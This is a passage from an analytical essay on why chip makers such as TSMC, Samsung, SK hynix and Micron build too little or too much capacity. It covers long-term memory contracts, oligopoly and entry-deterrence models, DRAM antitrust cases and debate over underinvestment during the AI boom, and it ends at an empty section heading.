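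The memory makers began similar checks around the start of 2026. TrendForce's *Samsung, SK hynix and Micron Reportedly Rein In Orders to Curb Hoarding* (2026), citing Nikkei Asia, reported in January that the three companies were asking buyers to name their own customers and say how much those customers had ordered. According to Tom's Hardware's *Samsung, SK Hynix, and Micron work to block memory hoarding*, the companies were acting separately. Buyers had overbooked and built up stocks during the pandemic, then almost stopped ordering when demand weakened in 2022. Buyers without large stocks would have to keep buying some memory even in a slump.

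Such questions can reveal when a distributor or server maker is ordering for customers it doesn't have. They are less useful for detecting when a cloud company is buying too much for its own data centres, as happened before the 2019 downturn.

### What a false signal costs the sender

A manufacturer can learn more from a demand signal if a false one would be expensive to send. The table ranks the main kinds by that cost, from lowest to highest.

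| Signal | What a customer loses if it doesn't buy | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Forecast | Some credibility | Customers' estimates of their needs for 2029 |
| Letter of intent | Credibility, and perhaps some public embarrassment | OpenAI's letters with Samsung and SK hynix, October 2025 |
| Order it can cancel | A cancellation fee, if there is one | Many ordinary orders for components |
| Binding agreement | Payment for the agreed minimum, if the supplier can enforce it | Micron's agreements of 2026 |
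| Prepayment | Money it has already handed over | $18 billion in cash deposits to Micron |

The OpenAI letters show that a customer can signal very large demand while committing almost no money. They referred to plans that would need as many as 900,000 wafers of DRAM a month, by some estimates about 40% of the world's output at the time. Because a letter of intent normally doesn't oblige anyone to buy, a memory maker that built capacity for the whole amount would have carried nearly all the risk, which ran to tens of billions of dollars.

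Some contracts make a forecast binding in steps. Lee and colleagues describe one in which the customer sends its first forecast 18 weeks before delivery, may later change it by up to 30%, then by up to another 15%, and must buy the final amount. A customer that first forecast 100 units could end up buying about 60 to 150. Such a contract helps a manufacturer plan next quarter's production, but 18 weeks is far too short to help it decide whether to build a fab.

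Chip designers also signal demand to TSMC outside their supply contracts, by spending money on designs for its processes. An advanced design can cost hundreds of millions of dollars, so a designer that has paid for one is very likely to want some wafers, though it may still be wrong about how many.

### The agreements of 2025 and 2026

Contracts used to give memory makers little protection. Micron's chief executive, Sanjay Mehrotra, compared the industry's old "long-term agreements" to a handshake, saying in August 2026 that they had lasted only 12 months and had not obliged customers to buy, as 박 reported.

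The new agreements are longer and stricter. The memory terms in the table come mainly from a comparison, *삼성·SK·마이크론의 '메모리 5년 계약' 시대의 다른 셈 법* (박, August 2026). The last row describes a foundry contract.

| Supplier | Length | Size | Protection for the supplier |
|---|---|---|---|
| Samsung, memory | Five years, with the end date moving back by a year each year | 60–70% of DRAM and flash capacity, as planned | Advance payments; price floors for standard products |
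| SK hynix | Usually five years | More than ten customers; over half of 2027 and 2028 capacity | Deposits and pricing that vary by customer |
| Micron | Mostly to the end of 2030; three years for some customers, such as carmakers | 16 agreements, 14 of them worth at least about $100bn together | Payment due even for chips not taken; price floors and ceilings; $22bn in deposits and other financial commitments |
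| Samsung, foundry, with Tesla | July 2025 to the end of 2033 | $16.5bn | Mostly confidential |

In November 2025 Samsung was reluctant to sign any multi-year contracts. By the end of July 2026 it had signed five-year agreements with five large data-centre customers and was close to signing five more, according to *Samsung signs five-year memory deals as chip shortage stretches to 2028* (Wang, 2026). The advance payments it held rose by 70.4% in the first half of 2026, according to *Samsung advances jump 70% amid shift to long-term memory deals* (Wang, 2026). By August it had received about a quarter of the advances due under the new agreements.

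Supply-chain sources cited in *Memory LTAs lock up 50-70% of capacity* (Han, 2026) put the share of capacity under long-term agreements in September at about 50% for Kioxia, 60% for Micron and 70% for Samsung and SK hynix. Customers now want even longer terms. In October, Alibaba, Tencent and ByteDance were reportedly asking Samsung for ten-year contracts (Shaik, 2026, *Chinese tech giants seek 10-year memory chip contracts with Samsung*).

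Micron's figures give the best idea of how much protection these agreements provide. A minimum of $100 billion over five years is $20 billion a year, or slightly more than half of Micron's revenue in its 2025 financial year. That would be very valuable in a slump. The $18 billion in cash provides less protection, since it would not quite have covered the capital spending Micron planned for its 2026 financial year. The rest of the protection depends on customers paying in future.

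### Who pays if demand falls

Most of the memory agreements fix the quantity more firmly than the price. The two sides typically renegotiate prices every year or half-year, within limits. If demand falls, the customer bears the cost of chips it doesn't need, and the two sides share the cost of lower prices.

Suppose a memory chip sells for 100 today, the contract has a price floor of 60, and a glut lowers the market price to 25. The manufacturer loses the 40 between today's price and the floor. The customer pays 35 more than the market price, so it has a strong incentive to break the contract. If it has paid a deposit of 18% of the floor price, roughly the share of cash in Micron's agreements, breaking the contract would forfeit about 11 per chip but save 35. The deposit alone would keep the customer in the contract only while the market price stayed above about 49. A customer that no longer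 needed the chips would save even more by breaking it.

Mehrotra said that Micron's price floors guarantee a gross margin far above any previous peak in the industry's cycle. The agreements are therefore very profitable if customers keep to them, but in an ordinary glut those customers would be paying far above the market price. The agreements have no exit clause, so a customer could leave only by renegotiating with Micron, going to court or going bankrupt.

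Bank of America, quoted by 박, expects long-term agreements to make memory prices less volatile. This seems right for chips sold under contract, but prices for the rest could swing more widely, because fewer buyers and sellers would have to absorb every change in demand. Customers that had to take chips they didn't need might also resell them, which would push down the open-market price when manufacturers had spare output to sell there.

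The agreements also end too soon to remove most of the risk of building a new fab. A fab approved at the end of 2026 would reach full output between late 2029 and late 2031, while most of Micron's agreements end in 2030. These agreements mainly guarantee sales from fabs that already exist or are under construction. Samsung's agreements could cover more of a new fab's life, but only if customers keep extending them.

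### How binding the agreements are

Past shortages give mixed evidence about whether customers honour long contracts. GlobalFoundries, an American foundry, signed many multi-year agreements with customers during the shortage of 2021. When demand fell in 2023, it let some of them take fewer wafers than they had promised to buy, often in return for payments or longer contracts. The agreements still reduced its losses.

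Long-term contracts faced a harsher test in the market for polysilicon, the purified silicon used in solar panels. Solar companies signed them during the shortage of the 2000s, often with prepayments, and had to pay even for material they didn't take. Prices then fell by more than 90%, and many suppliers agreed to new terms. Hemlock, an American producer, went to court instead. In 2016 a judge ordered a subsidiary of the German company SolarWorld to pay Hemlock almost $800 million. SolarWorld filed for insolvency the following year, which shows that even an enforceable contract can be worth little if the customer can't pay.

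The memory makers' customers differ greatly in their ability to pay for memory they don't need in a slump. Industry observers think the five data-centre companies that signed with Samsung are Amazon, Microsoft, Google, Meta and Oracle. The first four could pay for a great deal of unwanted memory. Samsung's second group may include OpenAI and Anthropic, whose ability to pay would depend much more on whether investors still believed in AI. Even a cloud company that could pay might ask for easier terms, and a memory maker hoping to sell it the next generation of chips would find it hard to refuse.

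A demand signal is also weaker if the customer is risking someone else's money. In September 2025 Nvidia announced a letter of intent to invest up to $100 billion in OpenAI, which planned to fill data centres with Nvidia's products. The chip designer AMD agreed that OpenAI would gain the right to buy up to 160 million AMD shares for a cent each as it bought AMD's chips. The companies selling the chips are therefore financing part of the resulting demand. If AI companies disappointed investors, Nvidia would lose sales and the value of its investments at the same time, and would probably order fewer wafers from TSMC.

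Telecom equipment makers such as Lucent and Nortel lent their customers billions of dollars in the late 1990s. Many of the customers failed, and the equipment makers lost both the loans and the sales. TSMC doesn't finance its customers or their customers. Wei was asked about this in July 2026 and said "So far, no", because the current arrangements were working well. Not lending protects TSMC from bad loans, but its orders could still fall if other companies stop providing financing. TSMC's reviews of its customers' finances are most useful for judging this risk, because they can show how much of a customer's spending depends on financing from its suppliers.

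Prepayment moves some of the risk to the customer, which then depends on the manufacturer's survival, as Renesas found when Wolfspeed went bankrupt. Buyers accept this risk more readily with Samsung or Micron than with a new company, so established manufacturers can raise money from customers more easily.

Shipping provides the best data on how long-term contracts work in a boom and a crash. Garcia-Osipenko, Vreugdenhil and Zahur (2025), in *Endogenous Rigidities and Capital Misallocation*, studied container ship leases from 2005 to 2015. During the mid-2000s boom, the average new lease lengthened from 8 months to more than 24. They found the same pattern in leases of bulk carriers and drilling rigs.

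Shipping companies wanted longer leases in the boom partly because they might not find another ship when a short lease ended. Each long lease took a ship off the market, which made ships harder to find and gave other companies a reason to sign long leases too. Memory buyers are in a similar position. Once contracts cover 70% of a manufacturer's capacity, a buyer without one has to compete for the other 30%. The move from one-year to five-year agreements may therefore reflect buyers' fear of being left without supply as well as confidence in demand after 2028.

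The ship leases held after trade collapsed in 2008. Companies remained tied to ships they no longer needed, and could end a lease early only if both sides agreed, which reportedly happened rarely. Only 2.1% of contracts were subleases, since other companies didn't want extra ships either. Garcia-Osipenko and colleagues estimated that badly chosen contract lengths cost the industry 5.6% of its profits on average, and more than 10% at the start of the crash. This is encouraging for a memory maker, because the shipowners kept their income while their customers bore much of the loss. But a customer has far more reason to fight a five-year contract worth billions of dollars than a two-year lease on one ship.

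Samsung decided to resume work on its P5 fab while it was still reluctant to sign multi-year contracts. This suggests that a lack of binding orders was not the main thing holding memory makers back. If it had been, they should have signed contracts before expanding. Distrust of forecasts better explains Samsung's caution in 2024, when memories of the pandemic stockpiles were fresh and customers had offered much less.

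## Holding back as strategy: market power, rivals and new entrants

Even a chip maker with reliable forecasts, no debt and no experience of a glut could still build less capacity than its customers want, because scarce chips sell for more. It can do this without colluding with anyone if its market share is large enough that a new fab would noticeably lower the price of the chips it already sells.

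### Sixty chips, forty-five or thirty

Suppose again that the price of a chip is 100 minus the number sold, and that a chip costs 40 to make, including a normal return on the fab. If many small companies compete, they keep building until the price falls to 40 and output reaches 60.

Now suppose three companies share the market and each chooses its capacity independently. If the other two make 30 chips between them, a company that makes q chips earns

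(100 − 30 − q − 40) × q = (30 − q) × q

The company's profit is largest when q is 15. A 16th chip would earn 14 above its cost, but it would also lower the price of each of the other 15 by 1, a loss of 15. All three companies face the same calculation, so together they make 45 chips, while a single owner of all three would make 30.

| Who owns the capacity | Output | Price | Total profit above a normal return |
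|---|---|---|---|
| Many small companies | 60 | 40 | 0 |
| Three independent companies | 45 | 55 | 675 |
| One company | 30 | 70 | 900 |

The French economist Antoine Augustin Cournot published the first analysis of this kind in 1838. It applies well to chip makers because they choose their capacity years before they sell the chips. David Kreps and José Scheinkman showed in 1983 that companies that first choose capacity and then compete on price can end up producing the same amount as in Cournot's model.

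Three independent companies still expand when demand grows. If the price becomes 130 minus output, a competitive industry adds 30 chips and the three companies add 22.5. Market power of this kind would weaken the response to a boom by about a quarter. TSMC's spending fell slightly in 2024 while its revenue grew by 30%. Market power of this kind probably can't explain such a weak response unless the company also had doubts about demand.

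The markup that independent companies aim for depends on their market share and on how strongly buyers react to prices:

(price − cost) / price = market share / price sensitivity

Price sensitivity is the percentage by which purchases fall when the price rises by 1%. For a company with a third of the market, the formula gives a price of 1.5 times full cost when sensitivity is 1, and three times full cost when it is 0.5. Memory buyers react weakly to prices, so memory makers have more to gain from restraint than the example suggests. But the formula describes the markup companies plan for, and the enormous memory margins of 2026 came largely from a boom nobody had planned for.

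### Restraint with and without an agreement

The three companies would each earn 300 instead of 225 if they all made only 10 chips. But if two of them stick to 10, the third can make 20 and earn 400. The others would eventually respond by expanding, and all three would go back to earning 225. At a discount rate of 10%, a company gains from sticking to 10 only if its rivals would respond within about six years.

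A new fab takes three to five years to reach full output, so this kind of restraint is possible but hard to sustain. A company that expands by converting old lines may escape notice for some time. Julio Rotemberg and Garth Saloner argued in 1986 that restraint is hardest to sustain in a boom, when a company would gain the most right away by abandoning it.

Economists call it tacit coordination when companies hold back because they are watching each other and expect retaliation. US law permits this, but Section 1 of the Sherman Act forbids companies to agree to hold back, even if prices and output would be the same without an agreement. Public statements fall somewhere between the two. When Samsung told investors in November 2025 that it would minimize the risk of oversupply, its rivals could hear it too. But investors had ordinary reasons to want to know this, so the statement alone is little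 evidence of why Samsung made it.

### The DRAM makers in court

The DRAM makers have broken this law before. Around the turn of the century, several of them agreed on the prices they charged large computer makers. Samsung pleaded guilty in the United States and paid a $300 million fine, while Hynix paid $185 million, Infineon $160 million and Elpida $84 million. Micron cooperated with prosecutors in return for leniency and paid no criminal fine, although TechSpot's *Samsung, Micron, and SK Hynix are accused of conspiring* (2026) lists it among the companies that pleaded guilty.

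The companies had fixed prices, not capacity, and DRAM prices still collapsed in the slump of 2001. The convictions are good evidence that managers were willing to collude, but not that collusion could control the cycle.

In 2018 American buyers sued Samsung, SK hynix and Micron, alleging that they had jointly restricted supply from 2016. The buyers had no direct evidence of an agreement, so they had to show what US courts call "plus factors", facts that make an agreement more likely than independent imitation. A district court dismissed the suit, and the Ninth Circuit, a federal appeals court, upheld the dismissal in 2022. Similar conduct wasn't enough, because in a market with three sellers each may find it profitable to follow the others' restraint. The case ended before the buyers could search the companies' internal papers, so the courts never decided whether an agreement had existed.

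A third case began on 25 June 2026, when 17 consumers and small businesses filed a proposed class action in California. They allege that the three companies, which earn more than 91% of worldwide DRAM revenue, cut output from late 2022 and moved capacity to HBM. They also allege that the companies then failed to expand production of ordinary DRAM while its price rose by 697% in 18 months. The companies called the suit a "repackaged version" of the earlier one, according to Law360's *Samsung, Other Chipmakers Want Price-Fixing Suit Tossed*. Judge Noël Wise disagreed and let the case proceed in November. LitNews' *Judge Refuses to Dismiss DRAM Supply Conspiracy Suit* (2026) describes which allegations persuaded her. At this stage she had to assume that the facts alleged in the complaint were true, so her decision is not a finding that the companies conspired.

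Wise gave no weight to the move to HBM by itself, because the plaintiffs admitted in their complaint that HBM was more profitable. She also sided with the companies on their public statements and did not rely on meetings at trade conferences. But all three had signed long contracts for HBM, while Samsung and SK hynix reportedly refused such contracts to large buyers of ordinary DRAM. Micron had announced the closure of Crucial, its 30-year-old consumer brand. None had expanded much despite record prices. She wrote that these were moves "it appears no reasonable firm would make without a prior agreement".

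That inference looks weak for new fabs. In the example, three companies restrict output to 45 without any agreement. Wise also compared fabs to oil refineries, whose capacity is hard to reverse once a company has committed to it. That irreversibility might mean that a company that halts a fab needs to know its rivals won't build, but it also gives a company acting alone a reason to wait until it knows more about demand.

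The nearly identical questions that all three companies began asking their buyers in January 2026 are harder to explain away. Wise found that the similarity strongly supported the allegation. She noted that the AI boom didn't explain the timing, because it was already years old. Hoarding might, because the shortage had become severe only in the previous few months. Hoarding explains why the companies asked similar questions better than why they used similar wording, though buyers who dealt with all three could have passed the wording on.

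Another dispute concerns DDR4, an older generation of DRAM. All three companies decided within one quarter of 2025 to stop making it, although it was still widely used. They blamed Chinese competition, but Wise would not consider this explanation because it was not in the complaint. Interviewed in *Musk's criticism of Samsung, SK's memory chip pricing* (Lee, 2026), the memory analyst Jim Handy also says that the Chinese company CXMT entered the DDR4 market so aggressively in 2023 that the big three abandoned it. This explains why they left, but not why all three waited about two years and then decided within the same quarter. The companies' formal answer is due on 7 December 2026. If the case gets that far, their internal documents would be far more informative than the evidence available now.

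### Why TSMC rations by allocation and memory makers by price

In October 2026 Elon Musk, whose companies Tesla and SpaceX buy large amounts of memory, wrote that Micron had been reasonable about future memory prices "while others have been extortionate", and that customers would not forget it. He didn't name Samsung or SK hynix, but they are the only other suppliers of similar size. Musk was not neutral, since he had thanked Micron in July for reserving capacity for Tesla. Micron was also earning margins of 90% on consumer memory, according to Tom's Hardware's *Elon Musk calls out memory makers over 'extortionate' chip pricing*.

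Handy replied that the market sets memory prices, and that a supplier charging less than the others would sell out to the first bidder and have nothing left for its other customers. He is right that a discount wouldn't create more chips, but a supplier can divide its output among customers without raising the price. The three companies' earlier capacity decisions also helped determine how scarce memory would be.

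TSMC rations in this way. Wei promised shareholders that the company would avoid sudden price rises like those in memory, according to Tom's Hardware's *TSMC CEO C.C. Wei says, ‘It will be a long time’*. The policy is easier for a foundry because a wafer made for Nvidia is useless to AMD, whereas a buyer of cheap DRAM can resell it at the market price. Traders may therefore profit from a memory maker's discount.

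Moderate prices also protect TSMC's future business, because a customer that felt exploited would have more reason to start the slow process of moving its designs to Intel or Samsung. TSMC gives up less profit than its restraint might suggest. Its gross margin has risen by about ten percentage points since 2024, and its return on shareholders' equity was 45.5% in the third quarter of 2026.

A price below what customers would be willing to pay also makes a shortage look larger, because they ask for more than they would at a higher price. The effect is probably small for AI accelerators, because the wafer accounts for a small part of their selling price. A higher wafer price would mostly move profit from the chip designer to TSMC.

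Morales (2026) reported in *Memory chip boss admits RAM prices are 'abnormally high'* that the chairman of SK Group, which includes SK hynix, called memory prices "abnormally high" in July 2026 and was considering a fab in the United States. He thought prices had to come down for the sake of chip companies themselves. High prices reduce sales of phones and PCs, annoy governments and help new competitors pay for their fabs.

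### Building early to keep rivals out

The threat of new competitors can make a powerful company build more instead of less. Michael Spence analysed this in 1977 and Avinash Dixit refined the argument in 1980.

Suppose one company supplies the whole market in the example, and a newcomer would have to spend 110 developing a process before it could sell anything. If the existing company builds capacity for 30 chips, the newcomer can add 15. The price is then 55, and the newcomer earns 225, which more than covers the 110. The existing company's profit falls from 900 to 450.

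If the owner first builds capacity for 40 chips, the newcomer's best option is to make 10 and sell them at 50. It would earn 100 but lose 10 overall, so it stays out. The owner sells 40 chips at 60 and earns 800.

To be deterred, the newcomer has to believe that the owner would keep producing 40 chips after a rival arrived. Suppose each chip costs 40, of which 30 is for capacity and 10 is for materials. Once the fab is built, the owner can save only the 10 by making one chip fewer, and its best choice is still to run every line. If the owner has only announced the fab, it would do better to cut its plan to 20 chips when the newcomer appears. The newcomer would then also make 20 and earn 400, so the announcement would not keep it out. In Spence's model, companies could deter rivals by holding spare capacity, but Dixit showed that this fails if the owner would leave the capacity idle even after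 a rival entered.

By this reasoning, TSMC's $265 billion plan for Arizona, which has no schedule, should worry rivals much less than the fabs it has already equipped there. Buying scarce lithography machines is a stronger move, because it adds to TSMC's capacity and leaves fewer for others. On TSMC's July call, Morgan Stanley analyst Charlie Chan asked whether competitors might take more of the machines ASML plans to make in 2028. Referring to Wei's remark about buying milk, he said he hoped TSMC would buy more "so other people cannot get it".

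Wei said on the same call that TSMC considers the competition every time it thinks about business. In October he said that the company had no intention of leaving business to others, as 张 reported. But with demand so far above supply, TSMC would have been expanding even without competition.

Deterring new entrants is more complicated for the three memory makers, because each might prefer the others to pay for the extra capacity. Richard Gilbert and Xavier Vives showed in 1986 that this need not lead to too little deterrence, since the company that builds the capacity also sells its output. But extra capacity will not deter a newcomer whose government will cover its losses.

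If such a newcomer is certain to sell 10 chips, three independent companies in the example will cut their combined output from 45 to 37.5, so total output will rise by only 2.5. An entrant they cannot stop therefore gives established companies another reason to hold back.

### Who could punish restraint

Samsung and Intel are the only other foundries that a large American designer of advanced chips could realistically use, and both are far behind TSMC. By TrendForce's count, TSMC had about 70% of foundry revenue in the middle of 2025 and Samsung about 7%. Samsung could spend the enormous profits it has since earned from memory on its foundry, and it has a long contract with Tesla. The US government owns shares in Intel. Apple and Nvidia are reportedly considering Intel for some of their chips in 2028, and sources told reporters that Apple had reached a preliminary agreement with Intel.

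These rivals could not have quickly taken customers from TSMC in response to its flat budget in 2024, because a designer needs several years to move a product to a new process. TSMC would also be slow to win those customers back, since a designer that has paid to learn Intel's process has less reason to return when TSMC has spare capacity.

In DRAM, CXMT is the most serious newcomer. Handy says that the Chinese government directs and subsidizes its expansion. CXMT and the other smaller makers together have less than 9% of DRAM revenue, based on the complaint's figure for the big three. CXMT can't buy ASML's extreme-ultraviolet machines, which the United States has kept out of China since 2019, but it has announced a more compact memory cell that could reduce its need for them. It also intends to make HBM.

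Musk expects Chinese memory output to surge by 2028, which could give large buyers an alternative to Samsung and SK hynix, according to *Elon Musk points to China's 2028 DRAM supply surge* (Li, 2026). He compared memory to batteries and solar panels, where Chinese companies mastered the technology and then came to dominate world production. Buyers have an incentive to talk up other suppliers during a shortage, but the Chinese memory maker CXMT does have an opportunity, since JPMorgan expected memory supply to fall short of demand by 20% in 2026 and 15% in 2028. Even if CXMT can't make competitive HBM by then, it can sell ordinary DRAM to the phone and PC makers that the big three have left short.

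Musk is also trying to become a chip maker through Terafab, a project that would make chips for SpaceX and Tesla in Grimes County, Texas. According to Zhang (2026), in *TSMC Weighs Texas Expansion, Confirms Talks With Musk’s Terafab*, its first phase involves more than $16.8 billion of investment. That is about three-quarters of what TSMC expects to spend on one fab in neighbouring Brazos County. Intel joined the project in April to contribute its expertise, but SpaceX and Tesla had yet to negotiate specific timelines and spending commitments.

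TSMC confirmed in October that it was evaluating a collaboration with Terafab, as Focus Taiwan's *TSMC evaluating Texas production, cooperation with Terafab* (2026) reported. The two sides disagreed publicly about who would run it. Musk said on 7 October that his companies would build and run the complex and that TSMC might sublease part of it. TSMC's Wei said on 15 October that "the fab has to be run by TSMC". By early November, Musk was willing to let TSMC build and operate Terafab, according to Seyfferth's *Musk könnte TSMC laut Digitimes doch die Terafab betreiben lassen* (2026), which relied on the Taiwanese outlet DIGITIMES.

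If that happens, a possible competitor would become a customer with its own building. Musk would get chips sooner than he could by learning to make them, and TSMC would gain capacity and keep a large buyer away from Intel. So a threat to enter the market can increase supply even if the newcomer never runs a fab.

### Telling prudence from market power

Prices rise when there are too few fabs, whether the owners feared a glut or wanted a shortage, so high prices don't show why a company held back. Its response when a customer offers to carry the risk of expansion is more revealing, because a company that feared a glut would then have less reason to refuse.

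Suppose the three companies in the example are making 45 chips at a price of 55, and a customer guarantees to buy 10 more from one of them at that price. A small producer would accept and earn a safe 150. But the extra chips would lower the market price to 45, so a company that already sells 15 would lose 150 on those and gain nothing overall. A company that profits from scarcity may therefore refuse to build even when someone else takes the risk, though one that is only being prudent should agree.

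| Observation | Company that fears a glut | Company that profits from scarcity |
|---|---|---|
| Demand exceeds supply | Runs all its existing lines | May leave some idle |
| A customer guarantees to buy the output of a new fab | Builds it | Still hesitates |
| A new building is ready and prices are far above cost | Installs tools unless it expects a slump | Installs them slowly even if it expects demand to last |
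| A rival is about to enter | Builds less, because it expects lower prices | Builds more if this would keep the rival out, and otherwise less |

The last row is the least useful, because both kinds of company may build less when they can't stop a rival.

TSMC looks prudent by these tests in 2026. It is getting more wafers from its existing fabs. In the past it usually stopped adding capacity for a process once it had reached its target, but it has kept adding it for 3-nanometre chips. It is also discussing how to use a fab that someone else would pay for. A company trying to keep wafers scarce would have little reason to do that, unless its main aim was to control a possible rival.

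TSMC's position in 2024 is harder to judge, because the lack of a comparable rival may have made caution less risky without being the reason for it. If TSMC had faced an equally good competitor, it would probably have built more that year, even with the same managers and doubts about AI.

The memory makers' record is more mixed. Samsung ran its memory lines at full capacity through September 2026, so it wasn't holding back chips it could have made. But its reluctance to sign multi-year contracts in November 2025 is better explained by a wish to profit from rising prices than by a fear of oversupply. Its acceptance of such contracts in 2026 is only weak evidence that prudence was the motive, because the contracts largely cover capacity it had already built or planned.

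Kioxia looks most like a company protecting high prices, because its fabs are half used and its budget is modest. But scarce tools and denser chips may explain part of its restraint.

The motives of Samsung and SK hynix will be easier to judge when their new buildings at Pyeongtaek and Yongin are ready, in 2027 and 2028. If either company then leaves much of its cleanroom empty even though customers are offering guaranteed purchases and ASML can deliver the machines, fear of a glut will be a poor explanation.

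## Do incumbents underinvest? The arguments and their premises

Whether chip makers underinvest depends on whose gains and losses one counts. Customers usually compare a manufacturer's capacity with the number of chips they have asked for. The manufacturer compares it with the capacity that would give it the highest expected profit. An economist might add the customers' profits to the manufacturer's, or consider the effects on everyone, including people who buy phones and people who fear what AI will do.

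The same factory can be the right size by one of these tests and too small by another. In the newsvendor example, a chip sells for 100, its materials cost 10, a unit of capacity costs 40, and demand can be anywhere from 80 to 160. The manufacturer's expected profit is highest at 124 units of capacity. If each chip is worth 300 to the customer that uses it, a missing chip costs the two companies 250 together, compared with 50 for the manufacturer alone. An idle unit still costs 40, so their joint expected profit is highest at 149 units.

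| Benchmark | Cost of one missing chip | Best capacity |
|---|---|---|
| Customers' stated demand | Not weighed against the cost of idle capacity | 180, if their forecasts add up to that |
| Manufacturer's expected profit | 50 | 124 |
| Joint profit of manufacturer and customers | 250 | 149 |
| Welfare of society | Perhaps 130 to 450 | 141 to 153 |

The figure for society is the hardest to estimate. A customer with more chips may simply take business from a rival. If business taken from rivals accounts for 120 of the 250, the best capacity is 141. If instead the customer's users gain a further 200 that they don't pay for, the best capacity is 153. Someone who thinks AI is advancing too fast to be safe might prefer less capacity than even the manufacturer would choose.

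### Thompson's argument

In January 2026 Ben Thompson argued in Stratechery that the hyperscalers could not meet demand for AI and were losing revenue as a result, because TSMC had kept its spending flat after ChatGPT appeared in November 2022. He expected this to continue. In his view, TSMC had already declined the risk of building more, so only a serious competitor could change its behaviour. Because he also considers TSMC's restraint rational, his criticism amounts to saying that TSMC builds less than would maximise the combined profit of TSMC and the hyperscalers.

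He is right that there was a shortage. In the autumn of 2025, executives at Amazon, Microsoft, Google and Meta told investors that they could sell or use more computing power than they had. Such statements help make heavy spending look safe, but the companies' sales support what the executives said. *Why Big Tech earnings are a crucial report card* (Chittum, 2026) reports that Microsoft's finance chief was still describing excess demand a year later. By then revenue at Azure, Microsoft's cloud business, was growing by 48% a year, and Google Cloud's revenue had more than doubled.

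It is less clear how much of the shortage TSMC caused. Wei said in January that the cloud companies had named TSMC's silicon as their bottleneck, since they had begun planning their power supplies five or six years earlier. But around the start of November 2025, Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, said the company had chips it couldn't plug in because it lacked finished buildings with power. *Follow the CAPEX* (Fitzgerald, 2026) reports that in October 2026 Microsoft cut its spending forecast for the year by $5 billion because other companies were late in delivering data-centre capacity.

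The dates don't fit the argument very well either. A fab approved in early 2023 would have reached full output between 2026 and 2028, too late for the customers who were complaining in 2025. Adding machines to existing buildings could have helped sooner, but in 2023 TSMC had idle capacity on some of its advanced processes. The supply of AI chips was then limited mainly by packaging, as Mark Liu, TSMC's chairman at the time, said that September. TSMC's flat budgets therefore explain the shortage of 2026 and 2027 better than the 2025 shortage the executives described to their investors.

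### What TSMC could have known

Thompson thinks TSMC doubted AI when everyone else believed in it. But in 2023, few of the companies that buy from TSMC's customers were backing that belief with money. The four hyperscalers together spent about as much as in 2022, and Amazon and Meta spent less.

Nvidia was better placed than anyone to foresee demand for AI chips. In the summer of 2022, it took a charge of about $1.3 billion, mostly for inventory it no longer expected to sell. In May 2023, it forecast revenue of $11 billion for the quarter already under way, far above the roughly $7 billion that analysts expected. Actual revenue was $13.5 billion. Since Nvidia underestimated even that quarter's revenue by almost a fifth, TSMC could hardly have known in 2023 how much capacity it would need in 2026.

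By mid-2024 TSMC knew much more about demand for AI chips. In July 2023 it had told investors that AI processors for servers made up about 6% of its revenue and would reach a low-teens percentage within five years. On a slightly broader definition, their share reached the mid-teens in 2024. The hyperscalers were also raising their capital spending budgets sharply. In July 2024 TSMC raised the bottom of its budget range for the year to $30 billion, but it ended up spending slightly less than that.

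Nobody could have predicted the full size of the boom from this, but TSMC could see that its forecast was years behind events. The case that it underinvested is therefore much stronger for the second half of 2024 than for 2023.

### Who lost, and whether they could have bought insurance

The hyperscalers' losses are smaller than the revenue they missed. A cloud company that gets a chip a year late postpones some sales, but it also postpones paying for the chip. The delay may even have spared the hyperscalers some borrowing. Fitzgerald calculates that their combined free cash flow, the cash left after capital spending, fell by 70% in a year to about $62 billion. It was negative at Amazon, Google and Meta in the latest quarter. The shortage also held back all the hyperscalers at once, so few can have lost many customers to each other. TSMC also missed high-margin sales.

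Customers could pay TSMC to build more if a missing chip costs them more than an idle machine costs TSMC. Suppose the customers in the example agree to cover 32 of the 40 that each idle unit costs. The manufacturer then builds 149 units instead of 124. On average, the customers pay about 950 and gain about 1,430 from the additional chips. The manufacturer receives the 950 and loses about 340 on the extra capacity, so both sides gain.

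Customers could have afforded to cover the cost of idle capacity. TSMC would have had to spend about $10 billion more in 2024 for its budget to grow as fast as its revenue. That is about 4% of what the four hyperscalers spent that year. Neither TSMC nor any large customer has disclosed an offer of this kind from 2023 or 2024.

Customers have several likely reasons not to pay in advance for new TSMC capacity. Nvidia paid suppliers large sums in advance during the pandemic shortage, and the charge it took in 2022 probably left it reluctant to do so again. Hyperscalers buy many of their chips through designers such as Nvidia, so they often have no direct contract with TSMC. Extra capacity also relieves the shortage for competitors, which gives each customer a reason to let another one pay. TSMC could reserve the capacity for whoever paid, but then it couldn't move that capacity to customers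 with more urgent needs.

Customers now make much larger commitments. According to Fitzgerald, Google had agreed to $924 billion of future purchases as of the end of September 2026, although that figure covers much more than chips.

### Whether only competition can help

The memory market is the best evidence against Thompson's claim about competition, because a few competitors are evidently not enough to prevent a shortage. Three companies sell DRAM, yet buyers ran short of it and its price rose far more than TSMC's prices did.

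TSMC also raised its 2026 budget by about $8 billion between January and July without having lost a major customer. Thompson could reply that the prospect of losing one was enough, since large designers were already considering Intel. Demand and the threat of competition grew in the same months, so we can't tell from the increase which of them led TSMC to spend more.

His claim that a second strong foundry would add fabs of its own is better supported. It would also make a glut more likely, a risk he accepts because he wants the industry to meet demand or, failing that, to have a proper bubble. His prediction that TSMC would continue to hold back the industry has been right so far. The hyperscalers now plan to spend $720 to $740 billion in 2026, so TSMC's budget is between eight and nine cents for each dollar of theirs, down from about ten cents in 2025.

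### Prudence, as the manufacturers describe it

The manufacturers say they are building for demand they have checked, at a pace they can sustain through bad years. TSMC said on its October 2026 call that it saw no sign of demand slowing, as 박 reported. Asian chip shares were falling sharply that day, so the company had an incentive to sound confident.

Samsung's emphasis has changed since it reassured investors about oversupply in November 2025. A year later one of its presidents, Kim Yong-kwan, played down the financial troubles of "neoclouds", smaller companies that rent out AI computing power. He said they make up only about 8% of the market, according to *내년 메모리 시장 엇갈린 전망…낸드값 하락·D램 공급 부족* (권, 2026).

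The memory analyst Jim Handy, who is no optimist about the industry, defends its past decisions well. He says that production in 2026 depends on demand forecasts made two years earlier, which proved too low. A company that built the capacity those forecasts justified acted prudently and was unlucky that demand exceeded them.

But prudence can also mean protecting a profit margin instead of profit. TSMC, for example, has promised investors a minimum gross margin. If it had sales of 100 at a gross margin of 62%, adding sales of 20 at 40% would raise its gross profit from 62 to 70 but lower its margin to about 58%. A company protecting its margin might turn down the extra sales even if they covered the rest of their costs, and it would then be building too little to maximize its own expected profit.

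### Handy's warning

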